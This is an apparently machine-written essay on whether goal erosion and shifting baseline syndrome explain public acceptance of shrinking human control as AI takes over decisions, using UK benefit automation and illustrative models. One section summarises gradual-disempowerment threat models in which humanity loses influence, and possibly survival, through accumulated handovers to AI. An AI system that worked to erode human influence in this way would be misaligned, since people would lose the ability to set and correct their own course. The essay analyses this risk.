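# Eroding Goals, Shifting Baselines and Public Acceptance of Reduced Human Control

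## Human influence, reference points and the question in dispute

Human control over a decision is the extent to which a person, not a machine, settles it. Governments and companies have handed many decisions to software, lately to artificial intelligence (AI). One worry is that as human control declines, the public's idea of a normal amount will decline too. People would then judge each further loss against a lowered standard, and it would look small. Two older theories describe standards that fall in this way: goal erosion, from system dynamics (the study of how feedback drives organisations, economies and other systems), and shifting baseline syndrome, from ecology. Whether either fits the spread of AI is disputed.

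Decisions on welfare claims in the United Kingdom show what such a change could look like. Until the late 1990s, the law gave these decisions to adjudication officers. The *Social Security (Northern Ireland) Order 1998*, as reproduced by the legal database vLex, moved their functions to the government department and let a computer make the decision as long as an officer was responsible for operating it. In Great Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* likewise allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to decide. Parliament has since extended section 2 to newer benefits, including state pension credit in 2002.

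The public statements of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have changed more than the core of that law. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, describes the department as stressing in 2021 that it did not make automated decisions, and that software replaced some rules-based processing steps but not the decision itself. In August 2023 the department amended its guidance on personal data. *DWP amends personal data guidance* (Trendall, 2023) reports that the new text mentioned automated processing in some decision-making and promised that a final decision in those circumstances always involved a human agent. In February 2026 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the department used automated decision-making in some areas, and that it told claimants when software may have made a decision about them and how to ask for a person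 to review it (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

These statements do not measure how many claims software settles, and officials may have meant different things by "automated decision" in 2021 and in 2026. Still, it is easy to extrapolate to 2028, thirty years after the Act, and imagine software settling most claims and claimants having to request a human reviewer. Someone first claiming that year would have no particular reason to find this strange, though someone who first claimed in 1997 would.

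### Human influence and gradual disempowerment

Human influence is the ability of people in general to steer what the economy, the state and culture do, which is a broader matter than who settles one claim. Officers might decide every claim by hand under rules that no voter or minister can change any more, so that human control is high but human influence is low. Voters might also choose to automate every claim while keeping a real power to reverse that choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has no seat of authority and no list of objectives, so its goals emerge from culture, markets and the competition of ideas. It can lose control through an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational.

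Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have been roughly aligned with human interests, and gives two kinds of reason. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, a state that needs thousands of people to staff its benefit offices depends on workers who can object, stall or resign.

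The argument is that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it removes that dependence, which weakens people's implicit influence and may weaken their explicit influence too. Competition speeds up the change because organisations that adopt more capable AI gain on those that do not. Misalignment in one societal system can spread to another, as when powerful firms bend a government to their interests. Eventually people may lose their influence for good, and in the extreme case their lives. None of this requires deception by people or AI. The summary in *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates an intermediate stage with a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and then sees the share price collapse. The summary also acknowledges that these systems often fail people badly, as wars and pollution show, and its opening claim is only that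 on balance populations have grown larger, richer and longer-lived.

Disempowered people need not be poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority while their effective influence disappears. The paper uses a shorthand scale for effective human agency, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low value describes a single moment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Choosing a value requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so two observers can score the same society differently without either being factually wrong.

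Gradual disempowerment is more structural and lasting than the situational disempowerment studied in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Situational disempowerment occurs when using an AI system leaves a person with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. Deferring to the system does not by itself count. Situational disempowerment could contribute to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI whose output drifts from human values outcompete people working alone.

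### Four levels of human control

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people. It includes simple rules-based programs as well as machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from data. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) defines it as giving a machine control over a decision in exchange for the best outcome. The definition fits someone who lets an app pick their investments better than it fits a benefit claimant, because the department chooses to make that exchange and the claimant is subject to the result.

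People can hand over control to AI to different degrees. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed Swiss adults in 2022 and again in 2023, using four levels of human control. They asked which level was best for each of seven decisions, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. Welfare claims were not among the seven, but the same levels can be applied to them.

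| Level of human control | The answer on offer in the survey | A benefit claim at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Only a human decides, without AI | An officer reads the file and decides |
| Human decision with AI help | A human decides and an AI system advises | Software suggests a result and an officer decides |
| AI decision with possible human intervention | An AI system decides, and a human always checks and steps in if necessary | Software awards or refuses and an officer checks each result |
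| Fully autonomous | An AI system decides independently | Software awards or refuses and no officer looks |

Engineers often call an arrangement "human in the loop" when a person keeps the main authority, and "human on the loop" when a person supervises the machine and can correct it.

The survey describes the "possible human intervention" level more strictly than the label suggests, with a human checking every decision. A system that offers only a right to ask for a review afterwards falls between this level and full autonomy. People who say they want "a human involved" may mean either arrangement.

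Real systems also fit the scale less neatly than the table suggests. One of the department's tools compares the illness that a claimant types in with a central list, finds the closest match and registers the claim. A human agent then reviews the case and decides. Formally, this is a human decision with AI help. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that the version in use from 2020 to 2024 matched 35 per cent of conditions correctly, and the later one 87 per cent. An agent who has to correct 13 matches in every hundred has less reason to check each one than an agent who has to correct 65, although the department trains its staff not simply to accept the result. The formal level of control can therefore stay the same while the practical level falls, and it may fall precisely because the software got better.

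Advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, raise a different difficulty. A model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides without seeing a risk rating or knowing that a model made the referral, according to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The record describes this as a safeguard, and withholding the rating does keep it from swaying the employee. But the model still determines which requests get extra scrutiny, and a scale that assesses one decision at a time does not capture that influence.

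### Reference points

A reference point, or baseline, is the state of affairs that a person treats as normal and judges changes against. Reference points are central to prospect theory, the account of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people respond more to gains and losses from a reference point than to the final state itself.

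Suppose, for illustration, that officers settle every benefit claim in 1998 and that their share falls by 25 percentage points each decade.

| Year | Share of claims that officers settle | Loss measured from 1998 | Loss measured from ten years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 100% | none | none |
| 2008 | 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 2018 | 50% | 50 points | 25 points |
| 2028 | 25% | 75 points | 25 points |

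Suppose that people protest only when they see a loss of more than 40 points. Those who measure from 1998 protest in 2018, while those who measure from the previous decade never do. The two groups live through the same events and care equally about human control, and they differ only in their reference point.

People can take their reference points from the past, a legal rule, a promise, or what they hear of another country. They can also compare something other than human influence. For example, a claimant whose reference point is a ten-week wait may experience a software decision within the hour as a gain, and hardly notice that no officer took part.

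Reference points that come from the past can move in three ways, which call for different remedies.

- **An institution resets its goal towards recent performance.** A department that meant to have an officer check every claim, and managed 60 per cent, writes 60 per cent into next year's plan. System dynamics calls this a floating goal. The reset usually happens in an office, on paper, and so it can leave a trail.
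- **A new generation starts lower.** Younger claimants do not know of conditions that they never saw, a condition known as generational amnesia. Here nobody changes their mind, and the average expectation falls because the people who hold it change. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly had this succession of generations in view when he named shifting baseline syndrome.
- **One person's own standard slips.** Some people forget conditions that they did see, which is personal amnesia. Others remember perfectly well and have grown used to the new state.

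The difference between forgetting and growing used to something is easy to overlook. An old record can correct a false memory, but it can do little to change the view of someone who remembers sitting across a desk from an officer and no longer minds that the officer is gone.

People may not notice some changes in their own expectations. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture, so they may experience AI-driven cultural drift as a change in what they want, never as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues also point to a lack of external reference points. If the argument is right, asking people whether they mind will not detect the problem. But capture and an honest change of mind would also feel the same to the people involved, so anyone who relies on the argument needs some outside way to tell them apart.

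### Three views and four questions

The ratchet argument holds that people will expect less and less human control as AI takes over functions, and that these expectations will not recover by themselves. People might oppose the whole change if it came at once, but they only ever face the latest small step, so that opposition never forms.

A rival view holds that people will notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers, although people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and so change the course of the technology.

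On another view, people can be right to lower their expectations, since those who learn that software does a task well have reason to stop insisting that a human do it. The important question is then whether they chose the handover knowingly. 80,000 Hours also draws this distinction when it contrasts futures that humanity might happily cede to AI with a handover that few would endorse.

These views differ on four questions. One is whether contact with algorithmic decisions makes people accept them. The ratchet argument holds only if acceptance grows with exposure, largely regardless of how good the decisions are. If people resist, exposure to bad decisions should strengthen their resistance. If they are revising their judgments soundly, acceptance should rise after good decisions and fall after bad ones.

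Another question is how attitudes and habits have changed since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and many people began using AI daily. Attitudes and habits need not agree. Someone can tell a pollster that only humans should decide important matters and let a chatbot make a dozen small decisions the same afternoon. The three views differ over whether the stated attitude or the habit reveals the person's real reference point.

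It is also disputed whether historical records correct lowered expectations. If people have forgotten how officers once handled claims, or never knew, showing them the record should raise what they ask for. If they have revised their standard for good reasons, or have become habituated to the change, the record should leave their standard roughly where it is. Finding that a record had no effect would therefore not distinguish reasoned revision from habituation.

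The last question is whether fixed standards hold. An absolute standard does not move when performance falls, and a best-performance benchmark, which takes the best result so far as the goal, can rise but not fall. One possible absolute standard comes from the Department for Work and Pensions, which is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a spokesperson promises that a member of staff will "always" make the decisions on the selected cases. An institution can drop such a promise under pressure, or keep it literally while software takes over the steps around it. A promise that nobody can revise also has a drawback for anyone who thinks expectations sometimes ought to fall, since it would keep an officer on the task even after claimants had good reason to prefer the machine.

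## Goal erosion in system dynamics

Goal erosion is the decline that can occur when a goal floats, meaning that it moves with performance. When performance slips, the goal falls too, so the shortfall looks smaller, people do less to correct it, and performance slips again. Researchers in system dynamics explain this with feedback loops. In a balancing loop, a shortfall prompts action that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. In a reinforcing loop, a change produces more change in the same direction. An organisation with a fixed goal relies on a balancing loop, but one with a floating goal also has a reinforcing loop that lowers both the goal and performance.

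### Origins of the idea

Several people developed the idea under different names. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the system dynamics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled growing firms in the 1960s. The conference paper *Learning to Manage Growth* (1998) dates this work to 1964 and 1968. According to the textbook account *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, the 1968 model came out of Forrester's experience advising entrepreneurs and young technology firms around Boston. It addressed why so few firms grow quickly for long.

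In Forrester's model, orders pile up when a firm cannot keep pace, and customers wait longer. Once the wait exceeds the firm's goal, managers come under pressure to add capacity. Forrester distinguished the delivery time management aims for from the operating goal the firm works to in practice. Goal erosion occurs in the model, though not under that name, when the operating goal drifts towards recent delivery times. Managers then feel less pressure to expand, so the firm stays too small and customers go on waiting.

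Forrester also made a broader claim that is easy to confuse with goal erosion. In *Social Systems Analysis* (1970), a report for the Science Council of Canada, he wrote that the way people interact with social systems tends to degrade them and lower their performance. He attributed this to bad judgment. People learn their intuitions from simple systems, apply them to complex ones, and relieve each pressure as it arises in ways that make things worse later. Unlike goal erosion, this can happen when people's goals stay the same.

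The management writer Peter Senge included eroding goals in a standard set of "archetypes", feedback structures that recur in many kinds of organisation. *Drifting Goals* (2016), a post by the modelling software company isee systems, says that Senge formally identified it in the second appendix of *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). The post also classes it as a special case of "shifting the burden", the archetype in which people treat a symptom and neglect its cause. Lowering the goal treats the symptom because it removes the shortfall without improving performance. John Sterman, also of MIT, uses the more neutral term "floating goals", which suits a goal that can rise as well as fall.

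The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called the pattern "drift to low performance", a phrase she used in a newspaper column on 29 August 1991 (Meadows, 1991), about a year after Senge's book. Her fuller account, in *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009), gives "eroding goals" as another name for the same trap. She finished a draft of the book in 1993, and her colleagues published it years after her death in 2001. Part of it adapts a 1982 article of hers, so her version may be older than Senge's, but the book does not identify which part. She did not claim to have invented the pattern. She described the book as the distilled work of dozens of people over thirty years, and named Forrester, Senge and Sterman among her teachers.

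### Two ways to close a gap

An organisation that misses its goal can raise its performance or lower the goal. *Drifting Goals*, an article in the management magazine *The Systems Thinker*, draws each option as a balancing loop because each shrinks the gap between goal and performance. Corrective action can take from minutes to years to produce results, whereas lowering the goal closes the gap immediately. For example, a company that once thought an eight-week delivery delay intolerable comes to accept eight weeks as its target.

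Another Systems Thinker article on the archetype notes that lowering the goal also removes the reason to try harder. This combines the two balancing loops into the downhill loop that Meadows describes, in which lower performance leads to a lower goal, a smaller gap, less effort and lower performance again. Lowering a goal that was wrong to begin with is not erosion, but both articles warn that managers find it hard to tell a needed correction from a rationalisation.

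Meadows's column and The Systems Thinker both discuss the American federal deficit. Meadows wrote that a deficit of $100 billion would once have been shameful enough to topple an administration, that $200 billion then outraged the press for a while, and that in 1991 a deficit of over $300 billion went almost unmentioned. The standard here is the largest deficit that people will tolerate, so it erodes by rising. The Systems Thinker describes the same process in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings act, which set deficit targets and imposed automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. In July 1990 Senator Rudman suggested that the targets might change, as long as the change came with a major deficit reduction.

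The deficit is a reasonable but loose example of goal erosion. Meadows did not adjust the figures for inflation or economic growth, so part of the rise in what people tolerated may not have been erosion. She also relied on her own impression of the press as evidence of the public's reaction.

Her main example was a car repair shop with excellent mechanics and reasonable prices. As it attracted more customers, waiting times grew. The owners raised prices and hired more mechanics, but they had no time to find the best ones or train them well. Customers ended up with higher prices, longer waits and worse repairs, until enough of them left to bring the shop down to the level of its competitors. The shop's performance declined, but nothing shows that the owners lowered their goal, and they may have been trying to restore the old quality throughout. The shop is closer to Forrester's growing firm,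 in which demand outruns capacity. *The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002) lists "growth and underinvestment" and eroding goals as separate archetypes, and the repair shop fits the first better.

Other examples in the column do show a goal moving. Meadows aimed to run six miles, then four, then two, and then stopped running. She wrote that President Bush replaced a goal of "no net loss" of wetlands with a policy that accepted losing a third of those that remained. The wetlands case is the clearest because anyone can compare the two stated goals without guessing what people felt.

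Her example of polluted beaches is harder to judge. American authorities closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers away at least 1,400 times in the summer of 1990. Meadows objected to a proposed national standard for when to close them, because she wanted clean beaches instead. But Maryland had no closures because it did not close beaches at all, so a national rule might have raised the standard there while lowering the ambition of the country as a whole. Closure counts can also mislead, because a state that stopped caring about pollution would report fewer closures and appear to have cleaner beaches.

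### An illustrative model

A small model shows when a floating goal leads to endless decline and when it does not. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Forrester, Senge, Sterman or Meadows. Its two quantities are performance, P, and the goal, G. P could be, for example, how thoroughly officers check benefit claims, starting at 100.

- Performance changes each year by **k(G − P) − d**.
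- The goal changes each year by **(P − b − G)/T**.

In the first equation, k is the fraction of the shortfall that managers make up per year, and d is a steady downward pressure, such as a growing caseload or the temptation to leave more to software. In the second, T is the time the goal takes to adjust to performance, and b is a pessimistic bias, the amount by which people underrate performance when they reset the goal. In this example, k = 0.2, d = 1 and T = 5 years, and P and G both start at 100.

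If the goal G stays fixed at 100, performance falls to 95 and stops there. At 95 the shortfall is 5 points, and managers make up a fifth of it each year. That 1-point gain exactly offsets the yearly loss from the pressure, so the goal keeps performance from falling further even though it is never met.

If the goal G floats and there is no bias (b = 0), performance never settles at a fixed level. Performance stays constant only if the shortfall is 5 points, as above, but the goal stays constant only if there is no shortfall, because otherwise it moves towards performance. These conditions can't both hold, so performance and the goal fall together. The shortfall settles at 2.5 points, where managers offset half of the pressure and the other half lowers performance by 0.5 points a year. In general, performance falls by d/(1 + kT) a year. After 40 years, it is at about 79.

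The table gives performance over time for these two cases and for two more in which people are pessimistic.

| Year | Fixed goal (d = 1) | Floating goal (d = 1, b = 0) | Pessimistic floating goal, no pressure (d = 0, b = 2) | Pessimistic floating goal with pressure (d = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 95.9 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
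| 20 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 96.5 | 85.3 |
| 40 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 92.5 | 71.3 |

The size of the shortfall is a poor guide to how well an organisation is performing. After 40 years, the organisation with the fixed goal misses it by 5 points, while the one with the floating goal misses by only 2.5, even though its performance is 16 points lower. The worse organisation would score higher on a survey that asked staff or claimants whether the service met expectations.

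The difference also takes a long time to show up. After five years the two organisations' performance differs by less than half a point, so it would be hard to tell whose goal was floating without a separate record of the goals.

Stronger correction slows the slide but does not stop it. If managers made up the shortfall five times as fast (k = 1), performance would still fall by about 0.17 points a year. A goal that adjusts more slowly has a similar effect. With k back at 0.2 and T at 50 years, performance falls by about 0.09 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the result of a fixed goal over a working lifetime.

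A floating goal can turn temporary pressure into a permanent, though limited, loss of performance, even when the goal has no pessimistic bias. Suppose the pressure lasts ten years and then disappears. With a fixed goal, performance climbs back to 100. With an unbiased floating goal, performance and the goal meet at 95 and stay there, because by then people have accepted part of the loss as normal and nothing pushes them to recover it.

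The model leaves out everything outside the organisation, including things that could stop the slide, such as people leaving, votes, lawsuits, a new manager who remembers how things were, or a legal minimum for performance. It also assumes that one party has a goal, can measure performance against it and has the power to correct shortfalls. In the banks and factories that the literature usually describes, managers do all of this. With human control, the public may have the expectation while a government department or a company has the power, so correction depends on whether complaints reach the people who can act on them.

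### When bad news counts for more

Meadows added that people tend to believe bad news more than good news, so they dismiss the best results as aberrations, remember the worst, and think things are worse than they are. Their goal follows what they perceive, so it falls below what they actually achieve.

Suppose performance alternates monthly between 94 and 106, with an average of 100. If managers give bad months twice the weight of good ones, they put the average at 98, which is a bias of b = 2 in the model.

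This bias can lead people who are doing well to do worse, even without any downward pressure. The goal settles 1 point below performance, performance sinks towards it, and both fall by 0.2 points a year, with performance reaching 92.5 after 40 years.

This result and Meadows's version both depend on two assumptions. One is that people slacken when they exceed their goal. If they act only on shortfalls, the goal drops to 98 but performance stays at 100. This assumption matters less when there is also downward pressure. With d = 1 and b = 2, the goal stays above performance, so performance falls without anyone slackening, and the bias speeds up the fall from 0.5 to 0.7 points a year.

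The other assumption is that people are pessimistic when they set the goal but accurate when they judge how far they are from it. If the same pessimistic estimate guides both, the shortfall looks bigger and people work harder. In the model, this effect completely cancels the damage from the bias. Performance rises by 1 point and stays there if there is no downward pressure. Under downward pressure, it falls by 0.5 points a year in the long run, the same rate as with no bias.

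So whether pessimism does harm depends on which part of the system it affects, and it could easily affect only the goal. Managers might set next year's target from a general feeling that things have been going badly, but run the daily work from accurate figures. Meadows gave no evidence on how common this is, or on how strong the bias towards bad news is in organisations. Her remark in the column that she might have been running marathons if she had set her goals by her best days illustrates the idea well but does little to test it.

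The bias is also the hardest part of the theory to apply to human control. Someone who exaggerates the failings of human officers might lower their standard for human decisions, as she would predict. But the same bias could also lead people to remember the worst mistakes made by software and want more human control. The feedback structure does not determine which kind of bad news people will notice.

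### Service standards in a British bank

The best empirical test of goal erosion is by Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*. They started from the hypothesis that services are especially prone to erosion because of three features:

- Staff produce a service as the customer receives it, so a company cannot build up stock for busy periods ("inseparability").
- The quality of a service is hard to see and measure ("intangibility").
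- Output depends on people's time ("labour intensity").

Human review of automated decisions has all three features. An officer cannot check next month's claims in advance, an outsider can hardly tell a careful check from a quick one, and every check takes someone's time. A bank's service standards are therefore a closer analogy to human control than the quality of a factory's products.

Oliva and Sterman built a formal model of a service organisation and fitted it to a consumer lending centre at a major British bank, using statistical estimation, interviews, observation and the centre's archives. Fitting the model meant choosing its parameters, such as how quickly managers hire or standards adjust, so that its behaviour matched what happened.

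They found that temporary increases in demand permanently eroded service standards and reduced revenue. The cause was an interaction between the surge and the centre's ordinary decision rules on capacity, overtime, how staff delivered the service, and what quality they aspired to. As in the illustrative model's case of temporary pressure, the goal had already moved by the time the difficulty passed. This is stronger evidence than a story like the repair shop because the researchers modelled aspirations and could check the rules against records and what people told them.

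The study is limited to one centre in one bank, and it had no comparison centre where managers held the standard fixed. The model reproduces the decline, which shows that its mechanism is sufficient to explain it, but a different mechanism might fit the same history. Oliva and Sterman tested policies for preventing erosion only in the model, so their results are predictions about what would have helped. Oliva has published the model and the historical data, so others can try rival explanations.

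Oliva and Sterman also went beyond what they had tested when they suggested that erosion often locks entire industries into a vicious cycle. They cited the American Customer Satisfaction Index as a sign of the wider problem, but two versions of their abstract give different figures. On Oliva's page, the index for services fell to 67.7 in 1997, nine percentage points below its 1994 value. The version on the journal's site, *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, has it at 69.4 per cent in 2000, down five percentage points from 1994. These imply different 1994 values, 76.7 and 74.4. The most likely explanation is that the fall to 1997 was nine per cent, not nine points, which would make the 1994 value 74.4 in both.

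Either way, satisfaction fell after 1994, but the two figures together also show that it rose by 1.7 points between 1997 and 2000. This rise is hard to reconcile with an industry locked into decline, although a partial three-year recovery does not rule out a longer decline.

Satisfaction is an awkward measure of eroding standards because people judge a service against what they expect. If customers had lowered their expectations as fast as the service declined, satisfaction would have stayed flat. A fall in satisfaction suggests, if anything, that customers kept their old standards longer than the companies did. The index therefore gives some support to the view that companies let their service decline, but none to the view that the public lowered its expectations too.

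### Claims the archetype literature has not tested

Most writing on eroding goals is advice for managers, and it illustrates the archetype without testing it. *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, Kim's summary sheet based on Senge's book, describes the same choice between corrective action and a lower goal. Articles like this help explain the structure, but they do not estimate how often organisations fall into it, how fast goals adjust, or how often a goal that slips recovers on its own.

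Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, use a system dynamics model to simulate a case from the Indian two-wheeler industry. They report that managers who took corrective action without lowering their goals performed better in the long run, however poor their current performance. Whether holding the goal works better in such a model depends on what its builders assume, for instance about whether staff burn out or give up when a target stays out of reach. The result shows that the theory is consistent, but a comparison of real companies would be needed to show that it is true.

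According to The Systems Thinker, drifting performance figures are usually a quick clue that the archetype is at work, but in the illustrative model this clue would mislead managers for years, because performance under a fixed goal also falls at first. Braun gives better advice when he says that managers need to identify the real variables in their own system before they can find where to intervene. For goal erosion, one of those variables has to be the goal. For example, a fall in the number of decisions that people make is not evidence that people have come to expect fewer.

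The same structure can also push goals upwards. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* calls this "soaring goals": each time people meet a standard they raise it, which creates a new gap and prompts more effort. Meadows therefore recommends basing goals on the best past performance, or else keeping them absolute. But a theory that allows goals to rise, fall or stay the same needs to predict which will happen in a given case. The Systems Thinker partly answers this by explaining that the direction depends on the relative strength of the influences on the goal, including competitors' quality, customers' expectations and internal pressure. Goals that come from outside the system are less likely to drift.

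In several of the standard stories, outsiders keep their standards and so end the drift, which matters when applying the theory to the public. The Systems Thinker describes a company whose quality slid almost imperceptibly until it fell below what consumers would tolerate. The repair shop's customers likewise went elsewhere. If goals eroded at all, they did so inside these firms, while customers judged the firms against their competitors.

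Meadows thought that the public's own standards could erode. She recalled doctors who made house calls, answered questions and charged affordable fees, and added that no one expected this any more. Expectations plausibly fell because patients, unlike the repair shop's customers, had nowhere else to go as house calls disappeared everywhere. Claimants who deal with a single government department are in much the same position. But patients may also have stopped expecting house calls because they preferred the care at well-equipped clinics, and Meadows did not try to separate the two explanations.

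The remaining assumption is that the change is slow. Meadows compared the drift to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, though she said she did not know whether the story was true. She argued that a sudden plunge would provoke a response, whereas a slow decline can erase people's memory of how much better things used to be, or their belief that things were better. She did not say how slow the decline must be, and memory and belief may fade at quite different rates.

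## Shifting baseline syndrome and the evidence for it

In shifting baseline syndrome, the standard people accept as normal falls because each generation starts from a poorer state. Ecologists use the term mainly for losses in nature, such as shrinking fish stocks or disappearing birds. Unlike goal erosion, it does not require anyone to have a target, because the standard can fall as one generation replaces another.

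The feedback is also less certain. Fishing reduces fish stocks regardless of what people remember about them. A downhill loop like the one Meadows described forms only if lowered expectations weaken public support for protecting the fish, so that the decline continues. Researchers have mostly tested whether people of different ages hold different baselines, and know much less about whether those differences change what governments do.

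### Origins in fisheries science and child psychology

Pauly, himself a fisheries scientist, set out the idea in a one-page paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the stock sizes and species mix at the start of its career, and judges later changes against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and these smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each scientist may accurately measure and report a decline, but nobody adds the declines together, so the profession underestimates the total loss and sets its recovery targets too low.

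Scientists made this mistake even though they keep records. Pauly suggests this was because much of the evidence about earlier seas consisted of anecdotes, which fisheries science had no accepted way of using. He cites a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly illustrates his argument but does not test it.

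The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea by interviewing children in Houston, Texas, in the 1990s. Many could explain what air pollution was but did not think Houston had any, although it was one of the most polluted cities in the United States. Kahn suggested that people take the environment they meet in childhood as the norm and measure later damage against it. He called this environmental generational amnesia, and later researchers generally treat his term and Pauly's as names for the same thing.

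The Houston interviews are consistent with Kahn's explanation but do not establish it. Children who have never lived anywhere else may find the air ordinary because they have no other city to compare it with, and they would do so even if it had always been that bad. To show that a baseline has shifted, researchers also need to know what the earlier state was and what people who saw it think.

### Conditions for a true case

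Older people often say that things used to be better, and sometimes they are wrong. For this reason the conservation scientists Papworth, Rist, Coad and Milner-Gulland proposed two conditions for identifying the syndrome, in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009):

- The environment must actually have changed.
- Any changes that people perceive must be consistent with the biological data.

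If a case meets both conditions, researchers can ask whether the syndrome takes the form of generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew the earlier state, or personal amnesia, in which people have forgotten it.

The table applies this to an invented village where researchers ask residents about house sparrows.

| What happened to the sparrows | What residents report | Likely explanation |
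|---|---|---|
| Numbers halved | Older residents report a fall, younger ones do not | Generational amnesia |
| Numbers halved | Even the oldest residents report no change | Personal amnesia, or they never noticed |
| Numbers halved | Residents of all ages report a fall | No shift in the baseline |
| Numbers stayed the same | Older residents report a fall, younger ones do not | False memory among older residents |

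Interviews alone can't distinguish generational amnesia from false memory, which Papworth et al. call memory illusion, because the residents give the same answers in both cases. Telling them apart requires a count of the sparrows. Interviews also can't distinguish personal amnesia from change blindness, in which people fail to notice a change as it happens and so have nothing to forget. For that, the researcher would need to know what the same residents said years earlier, since a sparrow count would not help.

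Age differences can also arise when everyone's memory is perfect. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* that learning takes time, so older people may know more than younger ones simply because they have had longer to learn. If so, today's 25-year-olds will know as much in forty years as today's 65-year-olds know now, and the community will have lost no knowledge.

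### A cohort example

A small calculation shows how much decline generational amnesia could hide even if people remembered their own past perfectly. Suppose that a resource, such as the fish in a bay or the thoroughness with which officers check benefit claims, falls by 1 per cent a year from a level of 100. Adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, and each treats the level when they were 20 as normal.

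A person aged *a* perceives a loss of **1 − 0.99^(a − 20)**. For a 20-year-old this is zero, for a 50-year-old it is 26 per cent, and for an 80-year-old it is 45 per cent. Averaging over all the ages between 20 and 80 gives

**1 − (1 − 0.99^60) / (60 × 0.01005) ≈ 0.249**

where 0.01005 is the continuous rate of decline that corresponds to a fall of 1 per cent a year. The average perceived loss is therefore about 25 per cent. The table shows how it gets there if the resource was stable before year 0.

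| Year | Level of the resource | True loss since year 0 | Average perceived loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 82 | 18% | 15% |
| 40 | 67 | 33% | 23% |
| 60 | 55 | 45% | 25% |
| 100 | 37 | 63% | 25% |
| 200 | 13 | 87% | 25% |

For the first twenty years, people's perceptions are fairly accurate, because most adults remember the original level. After 60 years, everyone who was an adult in year 0 has left the population. From then on, the average perceived loss stays at 25 per cent however much of the resource disappears, because each generation sees the same proportional decline during its lifetime. After 100 years, the average adult's idea of normal is about half the original level.

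Perceived losses also vary around the average, which matters if people act only on large losses. Suppose that people demand action when they perceive a loss of more than 40 per cent. The true loss passes that mark in year 51, but only people over about 70 perceive a loss that large. They make up 15 per cent of adults in year 60, in year 100 and in year 200, so demand for action does not grow as the case for it gets stronger.

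If the decline stops in year 100, the perceived loss shrinks as older people die, and by year 160 nobody perceives any loss. A permanent loss of 63 per cent has become normal, much as a temporary pressure can permanently change an organisation with a floating goal. A faster decline is easier to notice. At 2 per cent a year, the average perceived loss settles at 42 per cent instead of 25, although the true loss after 100 years is also greater, at 87 per cent.

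The example assumes that nobody learns about the past from parents, books or records, so it understates the perceived loss. It also assumes that nobody forgets or gets used to the new level, which overstates the loss. Which error is larger is an empirical question.

### What the 2024 review counted

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 quantitative studies that related people's age, or their years of experience in work such as fishing, to their perceived environmental baselines. The studies contained 77 measures of perception from 30 countries. Of these, 42 concerned climate change, 23 the depletion of natural resources (mostly fish), 7 other environmental degradation, and 5 the loss of biodiversity. Roughly four-fifths involved people who work directly with nature, such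 as farmers and fishers.

Soga and Gaston used vote counting because the studies differed too much in design to combine their results into one estimate. They put each measure into one of three groups by the direction of its result, ignoring size and statistical significance. If a study had several results for the same measure, they classed the measure as unclear unless at least about 70 per cent of those results pointed the same way.

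| Group of measures | Older people held higher baselines | Younger people held higher baselines | Unclear or conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 9 | 13 |
| Climate change | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Natural resource depletion | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
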